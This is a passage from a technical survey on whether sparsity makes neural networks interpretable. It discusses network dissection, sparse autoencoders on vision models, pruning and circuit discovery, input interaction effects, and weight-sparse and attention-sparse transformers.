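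4. A unit counted as a detector of its best concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and a layer's total was the number of different concepts detected.

A low threshold is reasonable because the marked areas are small. If a concept covers 5% of the total area and all of a unit's marked 0.5% lies inside it, the score is 0.10. In a rougher check on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people.

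Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer, in an AlexNet trained to recognise kinds of places. Each new unit was a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. The number of concepts detected fell by 80%, and smaller rotations lowered it by less. As with the rotated cat-and-car layer, the next layer can undo the rotation. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), confirmed this on a similar AlexNet by retraining the later layers, which reached 51.9% accuracy with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

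Earlier work had found that random combinations of units were as interpretable as the units themselves. The rotation test contradicts this and shows that interpretability in this layer depends on the axes that training produced. Task accuracy can't explain why training produced those axes, because the rotated layer supports the same accuracy.

The activation function probably can. In the retraining test, the rotation came after the activation function. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) instead rotated layers of a small image classifier before the activation function, froze them and retrained the rest. The network lost about as much accuracy as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. Godfrey and colleagues had found a similar effect.

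Other axes can be easier to interpret than the original units, however. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched, without concept labels, for a rotation after which only a few units would respond to each place in an image. With an added penalty to keep units from becoming inactive, the new axes matched labelled concepts better overall than the original units did in two networks, a ResNet18 and a VGG16. The range of different concepts grew clearly in the ResNet18 but hardly changed in the VGG16. The original axes are therefore better than random ones but leave some concepts mixed.

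*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested whether separately trained networks learn the same axes, and found that their units match better than randomly rotated units do, even across different architectures and training sets. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khosla and colleagues have since found the same for vision networks and sensory areas of the brain. Its own tests on language models found a small but consistent effect, with the average correlation between matched units falling from 0.27 to 0.25 after rotation.

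Brown and colleagues are more sceptical. When they paired up the units of two trained image networks, the correlation was well below perfect and did not rise with network width. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the correlation between two untrained networks. The two results are compatible because the baselines differ. Trained networks can share some preference for particular axes and still have many units with no close counterpart. Agreement increased when two networks shared the same frozen first few layers, so part of the choice of axes seems to be settled early in the network.

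### What changes the number of detectors

Bau and colleagues also varied the task while keeping the architecture the same or nearly the same. An AlexNet trained to recognise places had more concept detectors than one trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Networks trained without human labels, for example by putting shuffled pieces of an image in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, as we would expect if its units reflect its training inputs.

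But changes to training and architecture also affected the number of detectors when the task stayed the same. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer and simplifying the output stage produced many more detectors at similar accuracy. Widening the layer further added few new concepts. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) got more detectors from a ResNet34 by adding a training constraint that makes its filters less redundant. The task seems to influence which concepts a network represents, while training and architecture affect how many of them line up with single units.

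### Sparse features that hurt the task

In some networks, training produces sparsity that makes the network worse at its task. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) studied fully connected classifiers, in which every hidden unit reads every pixel. The hidden units barely change during training if the initial weights are large (the *lazy* regime), but adapt to the training data if the initial weights are small (*feature learning*). On three standard image data sets, the lazy networks made fewer errors on new images than the feature-learning networks.

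Feature learning had left the other networks with few distinct hidden units. However wide the layer was, it behaved as if its number of units were at most roughly proportional to the number of training examples. This is a different kind of sparsity, which concerns how many distinct units exist rather than how many are active or connected.

Weight decay can cause sparsity. If a ReLU unit has input weights of length a and an output weight b, it can be rescaled without changing the network's output, so only the product ab matters. Weight decay penalises a² + b², which is at least 2|ab| for a given product. Minimising the penalty therefore acts like the lasso on ab and tends to eliminate units. Very small initial weights had a similar effect without weight decay.

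A function built from a few ReLU units has a few sharp creases, so it is a poor fit for a target that varies smoothly in every direction. Petrini and colleagues calculated the effect on error for very smooth random functions on a sphere. In five dimensions, ten times as much data divides the lazy network's squared error by about 316, but the feature-learning network's by only about 56.

Image classification is similarly smooth, because slightly stretching or bending a picture of a cat rarely changes what it shows. The lazy networks' outputs changed less under such deformations, relative to random noise of the same size. This fits the explanation but does not prove that sparsity caused the extra errors. Petrini and colleagues say only that it is "plausibly responsible".

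The effect of feature learning depends on the match between the task and the architecture. Feature learning helps a fully connected network when the target has input sparsity, for example when the target ignores some pixels. It also helps modern convolutional networks on images, though Petrini and colleagues say the reason is still unclear. Sparsity in a network, like the few active units in transformers trained on random labels, is not enough to show that the task required it.

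### How many features does an image patch need?

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) trained SAEs on CLIP-B/32, a model that matches images with captions. These SAEs needed about 500 or more active features per patch, while SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small explain a comparable share of the variance with 12 to 74 per token. When the vision SAEs were limited to 64 or 128 active features, some features still responded to several unrelated things.

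Whether images are denser than text depends on whether one counts active features per token or over the whole input. CLIP-B/32 divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at a time, about 20 times as many. Joseph and colleagues point out that dividing the 500 active features per patch by 20 gives 25, which is within the range for language. Equivalently, a whole image uses about 25,000 active features, and a 1,024-token text uses between 12,000 and 76,000.

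This adjustment makes sense for comparing a whole image with a whole text. But an SAE describes one vector at a time, and each vector in this CLIP model has 768 numbers. Any complete set of 768 axes could describe the vector exactly, so a description with 500 active features isn't much shorter. It looks sparse mainly because 500 is only about 1% of the dictionary's 49,152 entries.

A more extreme case is an SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator. It has 122,631 active features for a single vector that summarises the whole image. That would be about 120 per token if spread over 1,024 tokens, but it is far more than the number of dimensions in the vector. Researchers have still used this SAE to steer the images Kandinsky generates, so a dense description can be useful.

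Joseph and colleagues leave the reason for the difference open. Images may carry more information per patch, or training methods designed for language may suit vision poorly. A dense description may also be appropriate because each patch has a colour, a texture and a brightness at once, just as each of the animals has both a size and a tail length. Comparing similar models with different patch sizes would help separate these explanations.

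### Does forcing sparsity help?

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) tested whether removing surplus connections from ResNet-50 image classifiers makes their parts easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights and retrained the network from an early point in its training. They then counted how many of 2,048 units detected concepts. The count never improved, and it stayed about the same until accuracy began to fall, when between a tenth and a sixth of the weights remained. After they had removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept.

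Studying single units might miss a simplification in how units work together. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) therefore looked for the circuits behind 100 image classes in a vision transformer, before and after pruning 70% or 90% of its weights. Pruned networks usually need finetuning (further training) to recover their accuracy, so Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy for comparison.

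Pruning made the weights more modular. The circuits also contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Counted in nodes (mostly single activations), the circuits were slightly larger. The average circuit used 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes in the original network and 15.6 to 15.9% of those in the pruned networks. That is more than 11,000 nodes for one class, far too many for a person to read.

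To make the comparison fair, Zhang trimmed the circuits until each matched its own network's decisions equally well, since a less faithful circuit can be smaller. Zhang also kept the network from amplifying the remaining signals when nodes were removed, because that amplification could make the pruned circuits look smaller than the original ones.

Finetuning also made the units most important for a class worse at distinguishing it from other classes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their average score was 0.853 in the original network and 0.773 after finetuning alone. Pruning to 70% and finetuning gave 0.791, so pruning did not cause the drop.

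The circuits seem to contain what each class depends on. Pruning 70% of the weights without finetuning cut the network's accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Circuits for related classes also overlapped more than those for unrelated ones, as Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) had found in *Seeing Through Circuits*.

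Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, report a "collapse" of interpretability, but they applied sparsity elsewhere, to the features of SAEs attached to a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder learned from simple artificial images with known factors, such as shape and position. During training, they reduced the number of active SAE features from 500 to 50. The share of dictionary entries that almost never became active rose from 1.2% to 34.4% on the dSprites data set and from 4.8% to 62.7% on Shapes3D. An ordinary sparsity penalty left even more entries inactive.

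| Study | What became sparse | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Bau | The weights of a convolutional network, with retraining after each round | Units that match labelled concepts | No change until accuracy fell |
| Zhang | The weights of a trained vision transformer | The circuit for each class | Fewer weights but slightly more nodes |
| Roy and colleagues | The active features of an SAE | Inactive entries, and entries that track a known factor | Many more inactive entries |

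"Collapse" is too strong a word for this last result. Inactive entries are unused space in the dictionary and don't show that the autoencoder has lost a part. On Shapes3D, 328 entries still each tracked a single factor closely, although the images have only six factors. The reconstruction error stayed stable, and a measure of how well the autoencoder separates the factors did not fall sharply. The number of specialised entries left on dSprites is uncertain because the paper gives it as 1,188 in one place and 328 in another.

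The two pruning studies are more relevant to whether sparse weights make a network interpretable, and neither found a benefit. Zhang suggests that pruning comes too late, because the network has already organised its computation around dense weights. A network that is sparse throughout training might organise its computation differently. Zhang cites work in which convolutional networks trained to have clustered weights developed smaller class circuits, although the clusters were no more specialised for particular classes.

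## Does a network's output depend on few combinations of inputs?

A network that is dense inside may still have an output that depends on only a few combinations of its inputs. Researchers can test for this input sparsity by masking some inputs and recording how the output changes, without looking inside the network.

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, give an example from a language model trained to rate film reviews. The model gave "Her acting never fails to impress" a score of 0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96. "Never" and "fails" each lower the score on their own but raise it together, so a separate score for each word can't describe what the model computes.

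### Counting combinations

Let v(T) be the output when only the inputs in the set T are visible. The *interaction effect* of a set S is

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

where |S|, the number of inputs in S, is the *order* of the interaction. For two inputs this gives

I({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

which is what the pair adds beyond the separate contributions of its members. The effect of S counts towards the output only when every input in S is visible, so each effect works like a logical AND.

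For example, a function of three inputs can treat a visible input as 1 and a masked one as 0. The function "x₁ and x₂" outputs 1 if the first two inputs are both visible, and parity outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are visible.

| Sets | Effects for "x₁ and x₂" | Effects for parity |
|---|---|---|
| Three sets of one input | 0 | 1 each |
| Three sets of two inputs | 1 for {1,2}, 0 for the others | −2 each |
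| One set of three inputs | 0 | 4 |

For example, the last entry for parity is 1 − (0 + 0 + 0) + (1 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 4. All seven non-empty sets have an effect for parity, compared with only one for "x₁ and x₂".

Parity is still a simple function, and it is sparse in the Fourier basis. Each term in that basis is +1 or −1, depending on whether an even or odd number of the inputs in some set are visible. Ignoring constants, parity is a single Fourier term, while "x₁ and x₂" needs three. With ten inputs, the AND of all of them has one interaction effect and 1,023 Fourier terms, and for parity these counts are reversed. As with the rotated cat-and-car layer, the same function can look sparse or dense depending on the basis.

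A logical OR of three inputs also has seven nonzero effects. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has done much of the research on these interactions, therefore allows OR terms as well as AND terms. This gives about twice as many terms as there are outputs to match, so many different combinations of terms fit the outputs. The group picks the combination whose absolute effects have the smallest sum, which favours sparse descriptions much as an SAE's penalty does.

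### How many interactions do networks have?

The AND interactions of any function add up to its exact output on every masked input. A good fit is therefore evidence about a network only when it uses few interactions.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) measured how many terms are needed for image classifiers, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, which classifies 3D shapes. Each example had nine or ten input variables. Ten variables give 1,024 masked versions and about 2,000 possible interactions. Models averaged 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions (those above a small threshold), and larger models did not have noticeably more or fewer. The 100 strongest interactions explained about 99.7% of the variation in the outputs.

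This is real compression, because 100 terms could not reproduce 1,024 unrelated outputs nearly as well. A list of 79 terms is much shorter than one of 2,000, but ten terms would be enough if each input simply added its own amount to the output.

Other researchers have also found sparsity, though their lists of interactions are often longer. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues computed every AND interaction for three models with about 20 inputs each, which gives roughly a million combinations for each model. Fitting a model's output nearly perfectly required up to a few thousand of these interactions, which is less than 1% of the total but far more than a person could read.

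Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, used the Fourier basis instead, partly because AND interactions amplify noise. Calculating the AND interaction of ten inputs requires adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so if the noise in each output is independent, the noise in the result has 1,024 times the variance. Their method handles about 1,000 inputs but can fail if the function is not sparse. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary to answer a question.

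Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that about 200 Fourier terms were enough to match the accuracy of a much larger fitted description on two tasks, one of which had hundreds of input words. The terms were also hierarchical, meaning that when an interaction among several inputs was strong, usually more than 80% of the sets formed by leaving out one input were among the strongest too. Staircase functions, which gradient descent can learn one step at a time, have a similar pattern. This may help explain why networks learn these interactions, but Butler and colleagues measured the pattern only after training.

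### Why the number might be small

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) proved in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that a network has few salient interactions under three conditions.

1. **Limited order.** No interaction involves more than M inputs, where M is less than the total. This concerns the function that the network computes.
2. **Monotonicity.** On average, the output does not fall as more inputs become visible. This concerns how the network responds to masking.
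3. **Gradual decline.** Masking does not lower the average output too sharply. If m inputs are visible and only m′ of them remain, the average must keep at least a fraction (m′/m)^p of its value, measured from the output with everything masked. With p = 1.5, halving the number of visible inputs must leave at least 35%. This also concerns the response to masking.

The averages determine the sum of all the interaction effects of each order. If those sums are small, and positive and negative effects don't cancel much, then the total strength of the interactions is also limited, so only a limited number of them can be large.

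For example, suppose the output is scaled to run from 0 with every input masked to 1 with every input visible, and the average output rises linearly with the number of visible inputs. The single-input effects then add up to 1, and the effects at each higher order add up to 0. Define η as the sum of all the effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. If η is 0.25, the absolute values add up to 4, so at most 200 effects can exceed 0.02 in absolute value. If η is 0.025, the limit is 2,000, which rules out nothing for ten inputs because they have only 1,024 combinations.

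The conditions on the averages don't guarantee sparsity by themselves, because a dense function can have large effects that cancel. Zhang, Ren and Lou measured an average η of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. These values make the limit useful in practice, but they come from the extracted interactions and don't follow from the conditions.

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the proof on three language models, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. Between 84.5 and 89.9% of the sentences met the monotonicity condition. The models averaged 29 to 51 salient interactions per sentence, well below the proof's upper bound of 184 to 293. Sentences that failed the condition had somewhat more interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but were still sparse, so the condition isn't necessary for sparsity. The 2026 paper drops the limit on order and replaces the third condition with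 a requirement that the average output change smoothly.

Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute the sparsity to "the property of the task" rather than to the architecture or to sparse weights. The task does matter, since a network that computes parity breaks the monotonicity condition. Its average output alternates between 0 and 1 as inputs become visible. Their paper lists this exception, along with periodic functions and outputs that contain random noise. But two of the three conditions describe how a particular network responds to a particular kind of masking. A task can encourage that response if doing it well requires coping with missing information, but an untrained network given the same task may not respond the same way. The proof shows that the architecture doesn't have to be special, which is a weaker claim than that the task alone produces the sparsity.

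### Are the interactions concepts?

Zhang's group often calls salient interactions "symbolic concepts" or "primitive inference patterns". In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) themselves questioned this description, noting that the effects might be only a mathematical rewriting of the output.

One difficulty is that networks usually have no setting for "input absent". Researchers have to replace a masked input with some *baseline* value, such as zero or the average, and the choice affects the interactions. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, illustrate this with the function

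f = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3)

at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, where the output is 1. With baselines of 2 and 3, masking either input gives zero, so the pair has an effect of 1 and nothing else has any. With a baseline of 1 for both inputs, the output with everything masked is 2, the single inputs have effects of −4 and −3, and the pair has an effect of 6. One pattern has become four, counting the constant. In general, m wrong baselines can turn one pattern into as many as 2^m.

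Their solution is to learn the baselines that give the simplest explanation. This is reasonable if the aim is a short description, but a researcher who chooses baselines for simplicity can't use the resulting simplicity as evidence about the network. Li and Zhang avoided this problem on photographs and tables by using average values as baselines, but the grey patches this leaves in photographs can create edges that weren't there before.

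The choice of inputs also affects the counts. For image classifiers, Zhang, Ren and Lou divided an early layer into 25 blocks, chose the ten with the highest average activation and left the other 15 visible throughout. For language models, they chose meaningful words and phrases by hand. Li and Zhang give the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner, as an example of an interaction. If a researcher treats the phrase as one input, the interaction between its two words becomes a single-input effect. The counts therefore describe how the output depends on ten selected pieces, some of which are phrases whose words people have already grouped by meaning.

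The same interactions recur from one example to the next, which is the best evidence that they are more than a rewriting of the network's output. Zhang, Ren and Lou collected the 100 most common interactions from photographs of people with glasses, using nine parts of the face as inputs. These covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average photograph. The figure for 3D models of motorbikes was 68.7%. A random list of 100 would cover about 10%, since nine inputs allow roughly 1,000 interactions.

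Li and Zhang found that separately trained networks shared about 50 to 95% of their salient interactions, depending on interaction strength, compared with less than 5% for random sets of the same size. The same interaction also usually pushed different examples towards or away from the same category. Even so, the group wrote in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) that it did "not yet deem" interactions faithful primitives, because existing methods did not guarantee that different networks would share them.

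Agreement between networks is good evidence that the interactions reflect the task, but it provides little evidence about the networks' internal parts, because interactions depend only on outputs.

### Untrained and overfitted networks

Interactions do change with training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, found that untrained networks have mostly medium-order interactions, which they attribute to noise in the outputs. We would expect this from noise because ten inputs, for example, form 210 sets of six but only ten sets of one and one set of ten. The noise in each interaction also grows with the size of its set. If every output were independent noise, the total strength of the AND interactions among ten inputs would peak at order six.

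Early training removed most of these interactions and strengthened the low-order ones. Later, interactions of progressively higher order appeared, at about the time the gap between training and test error began to widen. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the same two phases mathematically. The language model BERT-Medium was an exception because it began with low-order interactions. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) suggests that it had already learned them during earlier training on a large body of text.

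The higher-order interactions also carry over less well to new data. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a data set. Interactions shared by both copies made up more than 70% of the strength of single-input effects in one copy, but only about 33% of the strength of six-input interactions. In Li and Zhang's experiments, random labels made interactions less consistent across examples. When colour alone was enough to identify the birds in a set of photographs, the networks had few strong interactions between image regions.

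These tests separate trained from untrained networks better than the usual SAE scores. But they mostly measure the order and consistency of the interactions. The training curves show how strength is divided among the orders after rescaling, so they don't show whether an untrained network has a larger number of salient interactions than a trained one.

### What happens between input and output

Critics of explanations based on outputs, including Rudin, argue that a simple model can imitate a network without working the same way. Ren, Zhang and colleagues accept that matching outputs can't fully guarantee that the two work alike. They reply that interactions are also sparse, recur across examples and push consistently towards the same categories. This supports interactions as a description of the function the network computes, but it doesn't answer the objection that the network may compute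 it differently. The group also says that a network can have an AND interaction without any unit that represents it. The 2026 paper likewise attributes interactions to the network as a whole and says they are "not the only possible representation" of what a network has learned.

A network can also have understandable parts even if it has many interactions. A chain of nine XOR gates computes the parity of ten inputs. Each gate is easy to understand because it computes whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, but the output has 1,023 interaction effects.

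Butler and colleagues describe their method as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, before other researchers study how the model uses them. They also applied it inside the language model Llama-3.1-8B by masking attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers. Accounting for interactions also let them remove more heads than scoring each head separately did. These results show which heads depend on one another, but not what any of them does.

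## Does making a language model sparse reveal its structure or create it?

Pruning vision models after training did not give them simpler circuits. Gao and colleagues instead made small language models sparse during training and found circuits simple enough to draw in full. Ordinary language models may contain the same circuits in a form that is harder to see, or sparse training may have created circuits that ordinary models lack.

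### Training with few connections

The models were transformers trained to predict Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer until they reached the intended sparsity. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

To look for circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. They pruned the model for each task by giving every unit an on/off switch and adjusting the switches to reduce both the task error and the number of units left on. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

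The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark relies on an attention head. In such a head, the current position sends a *query*, and each position up to that point offers a *key* and a *value*. The head mostly copies the values of positions whose keys match the query. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embedding of the opening token shows whether the quotation mark is single or double.
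2. Two units in the first MLP block read this embedding. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A head in a later layer uses the first unit's signal as its key and the second unit's signal as its value. The last position always sends the same positive query, so it attends to the opening mark.
4. The head copies the value to the last position, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

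The whole circuit has 12 nodes (units, or places where the circuit reads from or writes to the residual stream) and 9 connections. Its main parts have another 32 connections that this task does not use, and some of these parts also respond to other things in ordinary code. A complete description of the circuit therefore leaves out some of what its parts do.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This could fail on longer lists. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one.

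Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model makes this mistake on long lists. This is good evidence that the description is faithful, because it predicted an error that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may also count brackets by averaging, although a different mechanism could fail in the same way.

### Smaller circuits at a price

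On average, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits of a dense model with the same overall loss. Part of this difference arises because a sparse network has fewer connections to count. If ten units feed into ten others, a dense network has 100 connections between them, while a network that keeps a tenth of its weights has about 10.

Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the models' predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights predicted better and had smaller circuits, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

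Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone will train frontier models this way. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

They also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones through *bridges*, learned maps that translate one model's activations into the other's at each layer. They trained a sparse model and its bridges together, so that a computation could switch between the two models partway through and still give the dense model's predictions. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for whether a line should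 end in a colon had a weaker effect.

The dense model must therefore have a direction that affects which quotation mark it predicts. This doesn't show that it uses the same circuit as the sparse model, because the sparse model was trained to match the dense one.

### Pruning for a nonsense task

In February 2026, another researcher repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The researcher measured circuit size by counting nodes, so having fewer connections per node does not explain the result.

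The researcher then tested whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model does not do. In the original task, the model continues a phrase about Leo with "he" and a phrase about Rita with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answers were "is" for men's names and "when" for women's. Pruning found a circuit that gave the nonsense answers with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

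This is possible because deleting units changes a model as well as simplifying it. Suppose one unit raises the score of "is" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Together they have no effect, but deleting the second leaves a circuit that favours "is". With thousands of units to choose from, pruning can produce behaviour that the complete model never shows. Earlier researchers had found that similar pruning could make even networks with random weights do well on vision tasks.

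Pruning also changed what the remaining units did. In one circuit, a unit that was positive for men's names in the full model became negative for women's names. In another, an attention head that focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly after pruning.

Some circuits also generalised differently from the model. One task was to choose the pronoun that continues a sentence, such as "him" after "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time. The researcher pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the resulting circuits did well enough on the original examples. Many of these were almost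 always wrong when both names had the same gender.

These are faults in the pruning method, and the researcher says they are little evidence of whether sparse training is worthwhile. Some may depend on the details of the pruning. The replication set deleted units to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations. The researcher suspects averages give more faithful circuits, but circuits found this way needed about 100 nodes just to choose a pronoun. Preventing the pruned model from amplifying its remaining signals, as Zhang had done for vision models, also made the circuits much larger.

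The comparison between sparse and dense models is less vulnerable to these shortcuts than any single circuit is, because the same pruning method produced both sets of circuits. It could still mislead if one kind of model offers more shortcuts than the other. The researcher proposed repeating the comparison with a pruning method designed to find faithful circuits.

### Can people describe single weights?

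Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by testing one weight at a time.

1. They set the weight to zero and found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most.
2. A language model wrote up to 100 short rules describing these places, such as "the word is 'import' or 'from'".
3. They restored the weight only where a rule applied, and then only where it did not. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. It could apply to no more than half of the text.
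4. They tested the best rule on new text, first on one sample and then on ten more.

The third step prevents a rule from passing just because it is broad. For example, the rule about "import" and "from" recovered all of the lost performance where it applied and none elsewhere.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed. The two story models come from the February replication and have the same architecture and training stories.

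| Model | Same text | One new sample | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The story models give the fairest comparison because they share their data and architecture. The difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparse training made individual weights easier to interpret. But the dense model may still have the same parts, each spread over many weights like the cat and car signals in the rotated layer.

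Individual weights also matter more in a sparse model because there are fewer of them. In a dense model, removing one weight usually changes the predictions so little that noise can hide any pattern.

Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. More of them may be legible than this suggests, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning. But a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. For example, one unit in the code model responded to numbers in general, while different weights feeding into it mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits. Rules for those weights don't explain how the unit combines them.

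### Making attention sparse after training

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) started with ordinary pretrained models and made only their attention sparse. They added a gate to every link between two positions in each attention head. They then trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping each model's loss at or below a target slightly above its original value.

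In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

The sparse models also needed fewer parts for particular tasks. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 9 attention heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 before the extra training. Across the tasks tested, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

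Draye and colleagues then used cross-layer transcoders to trace how features at one position affected features at another. It took about 16 times fewer key-query pairs to account for 90% of this influence in the sparse GPT-2 than in the ordinary one. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model.

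The small change in loss shows that the model did not need most of its attention links, but not that the original model relied on the few that remained, because training could have moved the computation into them. Draye and colleagues trained the sparse model to imitate the original model's outputs, which does not require it to keep the same internal steps. The copying heads use a mechanism that researchers had already found in ordinary transformers, so at least this part of the structure probably existed before the model was made sparse.

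### Sparse circuits in ordinary units

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B without changing the model. They studied how it chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". They estimated how much each MLP unit affected the choice, kept the units with the largest effects and froze the others at their average values. About 200 units reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and freezing only those units almost removed that preference. These circuits were about as small as circuits made from SAE features.

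Earlier comparisons made ordinary units look much worse because they measured the MLP block's output, after a second weight matrix had mixed the units together. Circuits measured there were about 100 times as large. No activation function acts on the individual coordinates of that output, so the difference supports the argument that activation functions help determine which axes are interpretable. Estimating each unit's effect more accurately closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

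The circuits are sparse in that few units matter for one choice. Llama's activation function rarely outputs exactly zero, so most other units are still active. Misleading pruned circuits can pass tests that, like this one, freeze the other units at their averages. But Arora and colleagues ranked the units by their individual effects instead of searching for combinations that worked well together, which leaves less room for shortcuts.

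Changing units inside the complete model is a stronger test. Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 units with large effects on the answer, Austin. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Other researchers had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same groups in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" units made Llama name the capitals of other states. For five of the six groups, altering the units changed Llama's top answer.

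Since nobody had retrained the model, this structure must have been there already. It is less certain how much of the structure people can understand. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 units by hand because the units' descriptions made sense, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

### Splitting dense weights into pieces

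A network can also have separate parts that match neither its units nor its individual weights. *Parameter decomposition* looks for such parts by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simpler ones. For the rotated cat-and-car layer, the sum is

(h₁, h₂) = x₁ · (1, 1)/√2 + x₂ · (1, −1)/√2

The first piece reads only the cat signal and the second only the car signal, even though all four weights in the layer are nonzero. If a picture has no car, removing the second piece changes nothing. Splitting the matrix by unit instead would give two pieces that are both necessary for every picture of a cat or a car. Parameter decomposition favors the first split because it uses fewer pieces per picture. As with an SAE, this result depends on cats and cars rarely appearing together.

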